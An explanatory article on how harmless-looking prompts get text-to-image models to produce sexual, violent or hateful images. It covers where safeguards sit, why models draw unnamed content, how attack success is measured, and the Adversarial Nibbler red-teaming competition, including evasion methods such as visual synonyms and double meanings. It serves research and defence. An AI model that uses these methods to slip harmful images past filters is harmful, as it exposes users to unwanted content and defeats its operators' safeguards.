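# Jailbreaking text-to-image models through implicit associations

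## How text-to-image systems work and where their safeguards sit

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL·E, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. It learns from very large numbers of captioned images what individual things look like and which things, styles and settings go together. Because of these learned links, or associations, words in a prompt can make the model draw something they do not name. This is usually useful, since users don't have to describe every detail, such as the grass under a horse, but the model can also add sexual, violent or hateful content.

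The companies that run text-to-image models forbid harmful images, and they screen both the prompts users type and the images the model generates. Jailbreaking means getting a forbidden image past those safeguards. Some jailbreaks use garbled text, but an implicitly adversarial prompt reads as harmless and still makes the model produce a harmful image, whether or not its author intended that. Following an ordinary prompt through the system helps show how an adversarial one can get past the safeguards.

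### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a brown horse in a snowy field" into a chat assistant that can generate images. A prompt filter checks the text before generation begins, and this request would pass every check described here. The simplest filter is a blocklist of words. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company combined blocklists with classifiers, which are models that sort messages into acceptable and unacceptable, and also relied on ChatGPT to refuse some requests itself. The checks have since become more extensive. In the system that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes, a language model compares each request with the company's policy before the image generator receives it, and a second model, the "monitor", then examines the text and any uploaded picture again.

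The system may next rewrite the prompt. With DALL·E 3, the language model GPT-4 expanded short requests into detailed ones, so the horse might gain a wooden fence and a low winter sun. The rewriting also served as a safeguard, because it removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI found that it sometimes changed details the user had given or added extra people to a scene. Because the model does not always draw from the text the user wrote, a check on only one version of the prompt can miss problems in the other.

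Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe the latent diffusion model as the main design in modern text-to-image generation. It works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and expands it to full size only at the end. A text encoder $E$ turns the prompt $x$ into vectors, $E(x)$, that guide the drawing. The denoiser, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step, begins with a latent of pure noise, $z_N$. At each of $N$ steps it estimates how much noise is still present, and a fixed sampling rule $F$ uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent:

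$$z_{t-1} = F\big(z_t,\ \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, E(x)),\ t\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate at step $t$. After the last step, a decoder expands $z_0$ into the finished picture. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different horse each time.

The prompt's vectors reach the picture through cross-attention, the layers through which they influence each part of the image. Every position in the latent supplies a query vector. Every token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) supplies a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ as the dimension of the attention head, one head computes

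$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each position matches each token. The softmax turns one position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the corresponding mixture of value vectors. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their contributions. In the example, positions where the animal is taking shape might draw heavily on "horse" and "brown", and positions lower in the frame on "snowy" and "field". Neither formula restricts the picture to what the user named, and it will very likely include legs, a mane and hoofprints that the user did not ask for.

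The last safeguard is the image filter, which checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI ran a classifier over every DALL·E 3 image to detect sexual or suggestive content, which it calls "racy". When the classifier flagged an image, the system could generate it again, using the classifier to steer the denoiser away from whatever had triggered the flag.

The middle of this pipeline varies between systems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports that the generator that followed DALL·E 3 is built into the general-purpose model GPT-4o, where the separate parts described above may not exist in the same form. The two ends have changed less, and OpenAI's 2026 systems still check the request before generating an image and the image afterwards.

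### Safeguards that change the model

Two other safeguards act on the model instead of on individual requests. Training-data filtering removes harmful images from the training set, so that the model has few examples to learn from. Concept erasure changes a trained model, or its behaviour during generation, so that it no longer draws a chosen concept.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data generally led the model to produce less explicit or graphic content when users asked for it, but also created or amplified demographic biases. Pictures of women made up a disproportionate share of what the sexual-content filters removed. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI therefore loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery.

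Filters of this kind cannot remove the harmless ingredients of a harmful picture. *The Freudian CLIP*, a Cybernetic Forests newsletter essay on DALL·E 2, explains that a model trained on separate images of two harmless things can combine them into a scene that looks like a forbidden one. A disturbing result therefore does not prove that the training data contained disturbing pictures.

### How the problem got its names

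OpenAI knew of this problem by the time of DALL·E 2, which it opened to a wider public in July 2022. Cybernetic Forests quotes the company's account of the model's risks, which defines "spurious content" as explicit or suggestive images that the model produces from a prompt that is neither explicit nor suggestive and shows no intent to get such images. OpenAI's example was a request for toys that produces images of real guns.

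The same account used a separate term, "visual synonyms", for the deliberate version. A user's portfolio page, *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, carries what appears to be OpenAI's definition of the term as prompts for things that look like the objects or concepts the filters block. According to the passage, training-data filters had weakened the response to direct requests, but a visual description could still get similar results. Cybernetic Forests also quotes OpenAI's admission that the line between innocent and purposeful cases is "hard to draw and highly contextual".

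The term "visual synonym" is older than DALL·E 3, although people often trace it to that model's system card of October 2023. In the card, OpenAI reported that early versions of DALL·E 3 were vulnerable to visual synonyms, and concluded that they "point to a weakness of input classifiers" and call for several layers of protection. OpenAI treated accidental cases separately, as unsolicited content. Everyday descriptions of people, written with no sexual intent, had occasionally produced suggestive pictures, above all of women. On test prompts chosen to provoke this, OpenAI found that the rate fell to 0.7 percent in the launch version.

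Academic researchers mostly dropped the distinction. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), which describes a public competition to find such failures, defines "implicitly adversarial" prompts as those that trigger unsafe images "for non-obvious reasons", and ties the term closely to OpenAI's "spurious content". The definition it quotes lacks the clause about intent. That clause would have excluded the competition's entries, because the entrants intended to find unsafe images. *Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "implicit prompt" for any prompt that hints at a target without naming it, even if the target is as harmless as the Eiffel Tower.

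### When an attempt counts as a success

A judge is the person or classifier that decides whether a prompt or an image counts as harmful. Write $T(x)$ for the image that a system $T$ produces from the prompt $x$. An attempt succeeds when

$$J_{\text{text}}(x) = \text{safe} \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{image}}(T(x)) = \text{unsafe}$$

where $J_{\text{text}}$ and $J_{\text{image}}$ are the judges of text and of images. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, express the same test as a function that equals 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Its average over many attempts is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the prompt passes as safe and the judge finds the image harmful. Since $T(x)$ depends on the starting noise, a prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

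OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI generated 3,112 images in the model's standard mode from prompts it had designed to elicit forbidden pictures. Its grader found 685 of the images in violation. The prompt check would have caught 529 of these. In the other 156 cases, about 5 percent of all attempts, the prompt would have passed the check but the image was harmful. By subtraction, the image check would have caught 129 of the 156, and 27 would have reached the user. If the prompt check serves as the judge of text, all 156 are successes in the formal sense. The figures don't show how many of those prompts a person would consider harmless, because a filter can also miss a fairly blunt request.

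The test ignores intent, so it also covers accidents, which do happen. In *Fake it till you make it* (2022), researchers who wanted synthetic training pictures gave Stable Diffusion the names of 100 ordinary animals and objects, with its safety filter switched off. Prompts for two of the objects produced some nudity, and adding a neutral definition made the effect stronger for one of them. MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023) describes ordinary terms from reproductive medicine that led to gory or sexual pictures, probably because of associations the models had learned. Midjourney banned the words. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health at MIT, told the magazine that developers resort to such blanket bans because they do not yet know how to audit their models systematically.

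Leaving intent out of measurement is sensible. A filter receives the same text from an illustrator as from an attacker, and an unwanted picture is no less unwelcome to the person who sees it if it was produced by accident. Intent does matter when a company decides how to respond, because suspending an account may be a suitable response to an attack but doesn't fix a fault in the model. OpenAI may also be giving intent more weight in its checks. It describes the monitor in Images 2.5 as trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as content policies, whereas its April 2026 description of the Images 2.0 monitor mentions only the policies. It is unclear whether the training changed or only the wording.

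The word "safe" is the weak point in the definition. Quaye and colleagues call the definition of harm "inherently subjective", and their quality checks support this. They mixed examples with known answers into the work of professional raters trained in safety annotation, who gave the expected answer 92 percent of the time for images but only 82 percent for prompts. The judgement about the text is therefore less reliable, and it is the one that separates an implicitly adversarial prompt from an openly harmful one. A strict judge of text will reject many prompts that a lenient judge passes, which lowers the attack success rate even though the model has not changed.

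Text checks and image checks cannot substitute for each other. OpenAI at first trained the DALL·E 3 image classifier on pictures labelled according to their prompts, assuming that each picture would closely match its text. But prompts that the text check had flagged as unsafe could still produce safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used the consensus of ten gradings per image. This makes the result more consistent, but the gradings still follow OpenAI's policy, and another company's grader could disagree.

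Policies also differ in what they cover. OpenAI said at the time that its rules for DALL·E 2 excluded political content as well as violent and adult images. Quaye and colleagues counted stereotypes as a harm, and OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 have separate categories for self-harm and extremism. Three categories are common enough to compare across studies: sexual images, which show nudity or sexual conduct; violent images, which show graphic brutality, blood or injury; and hateful images, which show hate symbols or glorify hate groups.

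Safeguards can handle prompts differently depending on the type of content requested. OpenAI tested its defences around GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, with prompts designed to break its rules. Of the sexual prompts, 89.1 percent ended in a block and 10.4 percent in a safe picture. Of the hateful prompts, 11.9 percent ended in a block and 87.7 percent in a safe picture.

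## How a model draws what the prompt does not name

A text-to-image model given the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" will often draw a horse, although the prompt mentions only a rider and a place. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model. They built prompts from words such as "jockey", "saddle" and "polo", left out the word "horse" and its variants, and ran the pictures through a classifier that picks one of 65 labels. The classifier chose "horse" for 75.5 percent of the pictures.

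### Co-occurrence in the training data

Take some invented numbers: of 100 training pictures with "jockey" in the caption, 95 show a horse. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of each picture, and the denoiser has to estimate that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption $x$. Training then adjusts the denoiser to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, E(x)) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

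The estimate with the smallest error is the average of the true noise over the training pictures that match that caption and could have produced that noisy latent. A denoiser that learned this perfectly would reproduce the mixture of pictures in the training data, so it would draw a horse in about 95 of every 100 jockey pictures. Leaving the horse out would increase its error on the training pictures that contain one, which are about 95 of every 100. The formula does not distinguish what a caption names from what else appears in the picture.

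An association is strong when a word makes a thing much more likely than usual. If 1 in 100 of all training pictures shows a horse (again an invented figure), the word "jockey" makes a horse 95 times as likely. Wang and colleagues used association statistics to find their context words. They searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for captions that mention the target, then ranked the words that occur alongside it. For "castle", the list includes "moat", "drawbridge" and "knight".

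A count of captions that name both a jockey and a horse can miss pictures that link the two. Someone who captions a photograph "jockey at the finish line" may not mention the horse, but the picture still links the word "jockey" directly to the animal. Wang and colleagues also did not retrain the model without such pictures, so their results don't show how many it takes to create the link.

Yang and colleagues found indirect evidence that the amount of training data about a person matters. When they described celebrities without naming them, the models were most successful at drawing those with the most search-engine results. The researchers suspect that these celebrities also make up a larger share of the training data, but search results are only a rough measure of that share.

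### The text encoder

Stable Diffusion v1.4 encodes prompts with the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues for the finding that such encoders often treat text as a bag of words, largely ignoring order and grammar. An encoder that does this gives nearly the same vectors to "a jockey leading a horse" and "a horse leading a jockey".

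If each word adds to an overall impression, "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" together can bring a prompt's vectors close to those of a prompt that names a horse. Wang and colleagues plotted CLIP's vectors for both types of prompt and found the two groups close together, not in separate clusters. The plot reduces vectors with hundreds of dimensions to two, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

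Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, ran a more direct test, in which they altered the vectors and looked at what happened to the picture. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors $h_i$ for a chosen set of tokens $S$, and replaced all the others with vectors $p_i$ from a prompt that contains only padding:

$$\tilde{t}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

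When $S$ covers a single word, the picture shows what that word's vectors carry after the encoder has processed the whole prompt, which can be far more than the word means alone. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "Gate" is enough to produce the bridge. SDXL-Turbo, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion that uses CLIP, stores much of the prompt in its end marker. Pictures generated from that marker alone matched the prompt 62 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the full set of vectors. This fits the idea that CLIP forms an overall impression of the prompt, but it doesn't show that CLIP ignores word order.

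Words interfere with each other less in FLUX, a newer model from Black Forest Labs whose main text encoder is Google's T5. Using 1,053 prompts from standard test sets, Kaplan and colleagues checked whether a picture generated from one item in a prompt would also show another item from the same prompt. This happened in 10.65 percent of 15,950 pairs. Some of these links are appropriate, such as the one between "old" and "man" in "a portrait of an old man", and the rate falls to 6.5 percent without them. In SANA, whose encoder is the language model Gemma, the overall rate was 17.45 percent. The model that judged these pictures matched human annotators only 81 percent of the time on this task, so rates this low are rough estimates.

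The test covers only things that the prompt names somewhere. It doesn't show whether the vector for "jockey" encodes a horse. Generating a picture from that vector alone would be an easy way to find out.

### Words with two senses

Ambiguous words give clearer evidence of where unwanted content comes from. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested DALL·E 2 on 17 prompts that each contain a word or phrase with two senses, and generated 12 pictures from each prompt. A person who reads "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" settles on one kind of bat, but DALL·E 2 drew both the animal and the wooden bat in 11 of 12 pictures. Across all 17 prompts, both senses appeared in 164 of 204 pictures (about 80 percent).

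Words also affected objects that they did not describe. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish every time, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. Across six such pairs of prompts, the stray property appeared in 97.2 percent of the pictures, against 15.2 percent for the controls. Nouns had a similar effect. "A zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing in 10 of 12 pictures, and changing the street to a gravel one eliminated the crossing. Across ten such pairs, the effect appeared in 92.5 percent of the pictures, against 6.6 percent for the controls.

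In a case close to the jockey one, Rassin and colleagues asked DALL·E 2 for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site". The prompt describes a crane without using the word, and the model drew a construction crane as well as a bird. "A bird and a construction site" did not have this effect. The description seems to have led the model to the concept of a crane, and the other sense of the word then appeared in the picture. Rassin and colleagues take this as a sign that DALL·E 2 maps a prompt to concepts before it draws anything. They give no count of how often this prompt had the effect, and they wrote all their prompts to bring out the problem, so their rates don't apply to everyday use.

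Rassin and colleagues could not tell whether the fault lay in DALL·E 2's text encoder, its image generator or both, because the model was closed. Kaplan and colleagues could, because they used open models. They extended the earlier set of prompts and kept 110 whose intended sense was clear to human readers but for which a model had drawn the wrong sense. On these prompts, FLUX-schnell, the fast version of FLUX, failed 94 percent of the time and FLUX-dev failed 79 percent of the time. The rates are high because the researchers had selected prompts that had already made a model fail.

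They then generated pictures from the ambiguous word's vectors alone. In 93 percent of cases these pictures showed the wrong sense, whereas pictures from the same word encoded without the rest of the prompt showed the right one. Replacing the original vectors with these cleaner ones, and changing nothing else, cut the failures to 14 percent for FLUX-schnell and 20 percent for FLUX-dev. Most errors of this type therefore arise in the text encoder.

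The same thing can happen with social associations. FLUX drew a fashion runway for "a businesswoman on a runway" and an airport for "a businessman on a runway". Pictures generated from only the vectors for "runway" in each prompt showed the same difference, so the association with gender had entered those vectors even though the word has nothing to do with gender.

Kaplan and colleagues also found the problem when they tried the 110 prompts on Nano-Banana, a leading commercial model from Google. The model is closed and they could not inspect its vectors, so they compared each prompt with a version that had a neutral setting, such as a football stadium instead of a baseball stadium. The original setting spoiled the ambiguous word's meaning in 26 percent of cases, and in 42 percent when it came before the word. These figures cannot be fairly compared with FLUX's 94 percent, because the researchers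 used a different test and had chosen the prompts for their effect on other models.

### Cross-attention and the denoiser

The jockey prompt has no "horse" token for cross-attention to use, so the horse must come from another source. The value vector for "jockey" may already contain features of a horse, because CLIP learned from captioned pictures that show the two together. Latent positions that attend to "jockey" would then receive those features too.

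The denoiser can also supply the horse. It learned from whole pictures, and most of those with a crouching rider had a horse underneath. Once the early steps have produced the rough shape of a crouching rider, the noise estimate moves the area below it towards a horse. Each step then starts from a latent that looks slightly more like a horse, so the effect builds up.

This account follows from how sampling works. Neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues separated the two routes for a prompt like the jockey's, and both may contribute to the same picture. There is evidence that the encoder and the denoiser can at least fail separately. When FLUX left a named item out of a picture, Kaplan and colleagues used T5's own decoder to turn the item's vectors back into words. The description was accurate in 67 percent of these cases. For example, a missing tuba came back as a musical instrument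 played by blowing into it, so the encoder had captured the concept but the denoiser had not drawn it.

### Classifier-free guidance

Stable Diffusion and many similar models strengthen the influence of the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser makes one estimate with the prompt $x$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

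$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, E(\varnothing)) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, E(x)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, E(\varnothing))\big]$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is 1, this is the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Wang and colleagues used 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion.

The difference in brackets reflects everything that the prompt makes more likely, named or not. Guidance should therefore strengthen the horse along with the jockey. A simplified calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Sampling with guidance roughly corresponds to drawing pictures $z$ with a probability proportional to $p(z)\,p(x \mid z)^s$. If all horse pictures are alike, and all other pictures are alike, the odds of a horse are

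$$O_s = O_0\,\Lambda^{s}$$

where $O_0$ is the odds of a horse in pictures generally, and $\Lambda$ is how many times as likely the caption is for a picture with a horse as for one without. With the invented numbers from above, $O_0$ is 1 to 99 and the odds without extra guidance are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. This makes $\Lambda$ equal to 1,881. Raising $s$ from 1 to 2 increases the odds from 19 to 1 to about 36,000 to 1.

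Real samplers follow this distribution only approximately, and few context words suggest an object as strongly as "jockey" does in the example. At a scale of 7.5, Wang and colleagues' prompts still failed to produce a horse about a quarter of the time. The strengthening effect on associations is inferred from the formula rather than measured. Wang and colleagues used the same scale throughout, so we can't tell from their results how the share of images with a horse would change with the scale.

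### Concepts as overlapping regions

Wang and colleagues also looked at associations inside the denoiser, in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a noise estimate. They recorded the output of one cross-attention layer at one step and averaged it over all positions in the latent, which gives a single point $\Phi(p)$ for each prompt $p$. A concept's region is the set of points from all prompts whose pictures show that concept:

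$$\mathcal{R}_c = \{\Phi(p) : \text{the picture from } p \text{ shows } c\}$$

By this definition, a prompt falls in the horse region whenever its picture contains a horse, even if the prompt doesn't use the word, as in "a jockey at the racetrack."

The entanglement coefficient, κ, is the share of a concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts:

$$\kappa(c, \rho) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\Big(\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c' \neq c} \mathcal{R}_{c'}^{(\rho)}\Big)}{\mathrm{vol}\Big(\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}\Big)}$$

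Separate points have no volume, so each region is extended by a distance $\rho$ around its points, as the superscript $(\rho)$ indicates. A κ of 0 means that the concept shares none of its region with other concepts, and a κ of 1 means that it shares all of it. Wang and colleagues use κ to derive a limit on how cleanly any method can erase a concept.

Nobody can compute these volumes in practice, because the space has too many dimensions, so the researchers estimated κ from samples. For each concept they used the same 50 prompt templates and changed only the concept word. They compared the horse with ten similar concepts and three unrelated ones, and kept as neighbours the similar concepts whose average point lay close to the horse's. The estimate is the fraction of the target's points that have a neighbour's point within $\rho$:

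$$\hat{\kappa}(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_c|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{S}_c} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{b} d(a, b) \le \rho\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_c$ is the set of points for the target, $b$ runs over all the neighbours' points, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. The researchers set $\rho$ to the median distance between pairs of the target's points. A horse prompt therefore counts as overlapping if a prompt for a neighbour, such as a donkey, lies as close to it as another horse prompt typically would.

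The table gives the estimates for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Its last column shows how often the unedited model drew the concept from context words alone.

| Concept | Estimated κ | Some of its neighbours | Drawn without being named |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador | 27.0% |
| car | 0.83 | sedan, van | 60.0% |
| bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda | 85.5% |
| horse | 0.81 | mare, pony, donkey | 75.5% |
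| cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx | 96.0% |
| butterfly | 0.66 | moth, dragonfly | 12.2% |
| tree | 0.63 | oak, pine | 61.8% |
| fish | 0.52 | salmon, trout | 11.0% |
| snake | 0.37 | python, cobra | 6.0% |
| castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace | 9.5% |

The high values are partly due to the choice of neighbours. A mare is a horse, and mare prompts alone cover 78 percent of the horse's points. Donkey prompts cover 41 percent and zebra prompts 30 percent. The castle's neighbours are other kinds of building, and each covers only 5 to 12 percent. Without the mare prompts, horses would still overlap more with their neighbours than castles do, but the gap would probably be narrower.

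The estimates also depend on the model and the step at which the researchers measure. The castle's κ is 0.77 at the tenth of 50 steps, 0.27 at the 25th and 0.20 at the 40th, perhaps because castles and palaces share a rough outline and differ in the details. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the castle's κ is 0.72. The order of the concepts within Stable Diffusion v1.4 changes much less, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on that order. The second decimal place deserves little weight. A fraction of 50 points has to be a multiple of 0.02, but 0.89, 0.81 and 0.27 are not, so these figures must involve further averaging or additional samples.

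κ is not a measure of how easily context brings a concept into a picture. The estimates come from prompts that name the concept, so they show how horse prompts overlap with donkey prompts and leave out the jockey. The two columns of figures agree only loosely. The three concepts with the lowest κ seldom appear from context alone, but the dog, which has the highest, appears in only 27 percent of pictures and the cat in 96 percent. The classifier may explain part of this, since "labrador" and "beagle" were among its labels and an obvious labrador might not have counted as a dog. Some concepts may also have more distinctive surroundings than others.

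Wang and colleagues applied the same estimate to text encoders to see whether the overlap exists before the denoiser runs. In SDXL's CLIP encoder, nine of ten concepts scored 1.0 and castle scored 0. In FLUX's T5 encoder, all five concepts tested scored 0 at each of four layers. T5 still places related concepts nearest to each other, horse beside pony and castle beside palace, but not near enough to count as neighbours, and a concept without neighbours automatically scores 0.

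Overlap in the text encoder also doesn't carry over directly to the denoiser. On the same ten concepts, the horse scored 0.72 and the pony 0 in SDXL's denoiser, although both had scored 1.0 in the text encoder. Wang and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive and don't claim to have found where the overlap begins.

FLUX's better-separated encoder did not stop it from drawing things that the prompt left out. The unedited model drew a dog from context alone in 26.5 percent of pictures, compared with 27.0 percent for Stable Diffusion v1.4. This is only one concept, but it suggests that an association can survive a change of encoder, as one would expect if it comes from the training data. It is unknown whether concepts overlap inside FLUX's denoiser, because FLUX processes text and image tokens together and has no separate cross-attention layers to measure. Wang and colleagues tried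 a substitute measure, but it gave an overlap of 0.99 even for an aeroplane and a teapot.

### Recognising a thing from its description

The jockey prompt sets a scene in which a horse is likely. A prompt can also describe one particular thing without naming it. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with ImplicitBench, a benchmark of more than 2,000 prompts. Over 200 of them belong to a harmless group called General Symbols, which covers landmarks, logos, food, clothing, architecture, art and festivals. The others concern celebrities and harmful images. The six models they tested produced harmful images in 13 to 33 percent of cases.

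For the harmless group, the researchers used GPT-4 to suggest well-known things in each category and chose about 30. They then had GPT-4 describe each one without naming it. For example, it described the Eiffel Tower as an iron lattice tower in France that symbolises the romance of Paris and French engineering. The six models were Midjourney, DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, and each produced four pictures per prompt. The researchers used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to check whether each picture showed the target. Because GPT-4V sometimes reports things that are not in a picture, people also checked the results.

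Overall accuracy ranged from 81.6 percent for Stable Diffusion v1.5 to 89.0 percent for DALL·E 3. All the models scored between 87 and 98 percent on food, but only 36 to 61 percent on logos. Yang and colleagues suggest that logos are too varied and abstract to generate accurately. A logo also has to be almost exactly right to be acceptable, whereas a bowl of noodles can look many different ways.

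The researchers report that accuracy generally rose with two automatic scores, one for the quality of a model's pictures and one for how well they match their text. The evidence for this trend is weak because five of the six models were within about three points of each other, so the trend depends largely on DALL·E 3.

With DALL·E 3, GPT-4 could have recognised the Eiffel Tower from its description and put the name into the rewritten prompt. Yang and colleagues think GPT-4's knowledge of the world may explain DALL·E 3's lead. If so, GPT-4 made the connection in words before the denoiser drew anything, and studying the denoiser's activations would not reveal it.

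Better models may not have more trouble with associations. Rassin and colleagues found that DALL·E mini, a much smaller model, drew only the common meaning of an ambiguous word, and that Stable Diffusion mixed up meanings less often than DALL·E 2 did. They suspected that DALL·E mini and Stable Diffusion avoided the problem only because they followed prompts less closely. Nano-Banana's 26 percent suggests the opposite trend. But these results concern different abilities, and a model that gets better at recognising towers can also get better at telling the two meanings of "bat" apart. Drawing a horse under a jockey is more like recognising the tower. Most people who ask for a jockey at a racetrack want the horse, so developers have little reason to train that kind of association out of a model.

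## The kinds of association that lead to harmful images

A model can learn links to sexual, violent and hateful content in the same way it learns to put a horse under a jockey. Much of the evidence on which links lead to harmful images comes from Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition in which people searched for failures and tried to explain them. According to *DataPerf* (2022), which describes the family of challenges it belonged to, the organisers concentrated on harmless-looking prompts because these are the hardest to catch by checking the text, and because the resulting pictures can hurt users who had no bad intentions.

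### The Adversarial Nibbler challenge

The first round ran from July to October 2023. An entrant typed a prompt into a website and received up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The website shuffled the pictures and did not show which model had produced each one. Entrants who found a harmful picture could submit it. They then described what it really showed and labelled the kind of attack in the prompt, the type of harm and any social group that the picture targeted. In all, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures.

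Five trained raters judged every pair, and entrants earned points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The majority considered the prompt safe in only about 52 percent of pairs. The counts Quaye and colleagues published imply that roughly 470 pairs, or 31 percent, met both conditions. The raters could see the picture while judging the prompt, which may have made harmless words look more suspicious.

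The collection is not a representative sample of failures. One entrant supplied about 37 percent of the pairs. Quaye and colleagues say they analyzed only a random sample of this person's entries, but their percentages for types of attack and harm imply a total of about 1,505 pairs, so those figures seem to cover nearly the whole collection. Website statistics suggest that over 70 percent of the entrants were in North America and Europe, and almost none in Africa.

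The table shows how many pairs received each attack label. A pair could have several labels. The raters labelled all the pairs independently, so their column is not a subset of the entrants'.

| Attack label | Chosen by the entrant | Chosen by at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| No concrete attack | 754 | 342 |
| Sensitive terms, such as words for social groups | 360 | 265 |
| Visual similarity | 210 | 87 |
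| Unsafe combination of safe concepts | 164 | 1 |
| Coded language or symbols | 147 | 336 |
| Other | 88 | 355 |

Quaye and colleagues chose these labels in advance. When they read the entrants' explanations, they found methods that the labels did not cover, including wordplay, negation and vague phrasing.

### Measuring which words go with which harm

The researchers also looked for words that occurred unusually often with one type of harm, using normalized pointwise mutual information. The basic measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often a word $w$ and an outcome $h$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

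$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,h) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,h)}{p(w)\,p(h)}$$

Here $p(w,h)$ is the share of all prompts that contain the word and lead to the outcome, and $p(w)$ and $p(h)$ are the shares for the word and the outcome separately. The fraction is the number of times as likely the word makes the outcome. Rare words can get a very high PMI from a handful of prompts, so the normalized version (NPMI) divides it by the highest value it could have for that $p(w,h)$:

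$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w,h) = \frac{\mathrm{PMI}(w,h)}{-\log_2 p(w,h)}$$

An NPMI of 1 means that the word and the outcome occur only together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they never occur together. For example, suppose that 1,000 prompts lead to 100 pictures with a horse.

| Word | Prompts with the word | Of these, pictures with a horse | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saddle | 20 | 16 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
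| polo | 4 | 4 | 3.32 | 0.42 |
| field | 200 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

By chance, 20 prompts with "saddle" would produce two horses. They actually produce eight times as many, so the PMI of "saddle" is the base-2 logarithm of 8, which is 3. "Polo" has a higher PMI, but it ranks below "saddle" after normalization because it is based on only four prompts. "Field" accounts for the most horses but scores lowest because it only doubles the chance of a horse.

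Every submission behind Quaye and colleagues' scores contained a picture that its entrant thought harmful. A high score therefore shows that a word is associated with one type of harm more than with the others, but not that the word makes harm more likely. Repeated prompts also distort the results. Nine of the 20 highest-scoring word pairs for violence appear to be consecutive fragments of a single sentence.

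### Visual similarity

Some prompts describe how a thing looks instead of naming it. OpenAI gives the example of asking DALL·E 3 for "red liquid" instead of "blood". The model has learned to connect words for colours, shapes and textures with things that look that way. A prompt for a small horse with black and white stripes may therefore produce a zebra.

Sometimes the model draws exactly what the prompt names, but people mistake it for something else. For example, flour sprinkled over a miniature village can look like snow in a photograph. A prompt filter could easily miss this kind of association, because flour and snow look alike in pictures but have little connection in text.

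Detailed descriptions can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues examined the prompts that had produced harmful images in their tests and concluded that overly specific descriptions of body parts were riskier than ordinary wording. Harmless details can together identify something the prompt never names, as with the description of the Eiffel Tower.

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the challenge, classes visual similarity as a method found mostly in deliberate attacks. This is plausible for substitutions, since few people would write "red liquid" without a reason. But people often describe things by their appearance, for example when they forget what something is called, so visual similarity probably causes some accidents too.

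### Double meanings

A word with two senses is linked to two sets of pictures, so a model may draw the wrong sense or both, as DALL·E 2 did when asked for a bat over a baseball stadium. If one sense is sexual or violent, the prompt still looks harmless because readers pick the sense that fits and may not notice the other.

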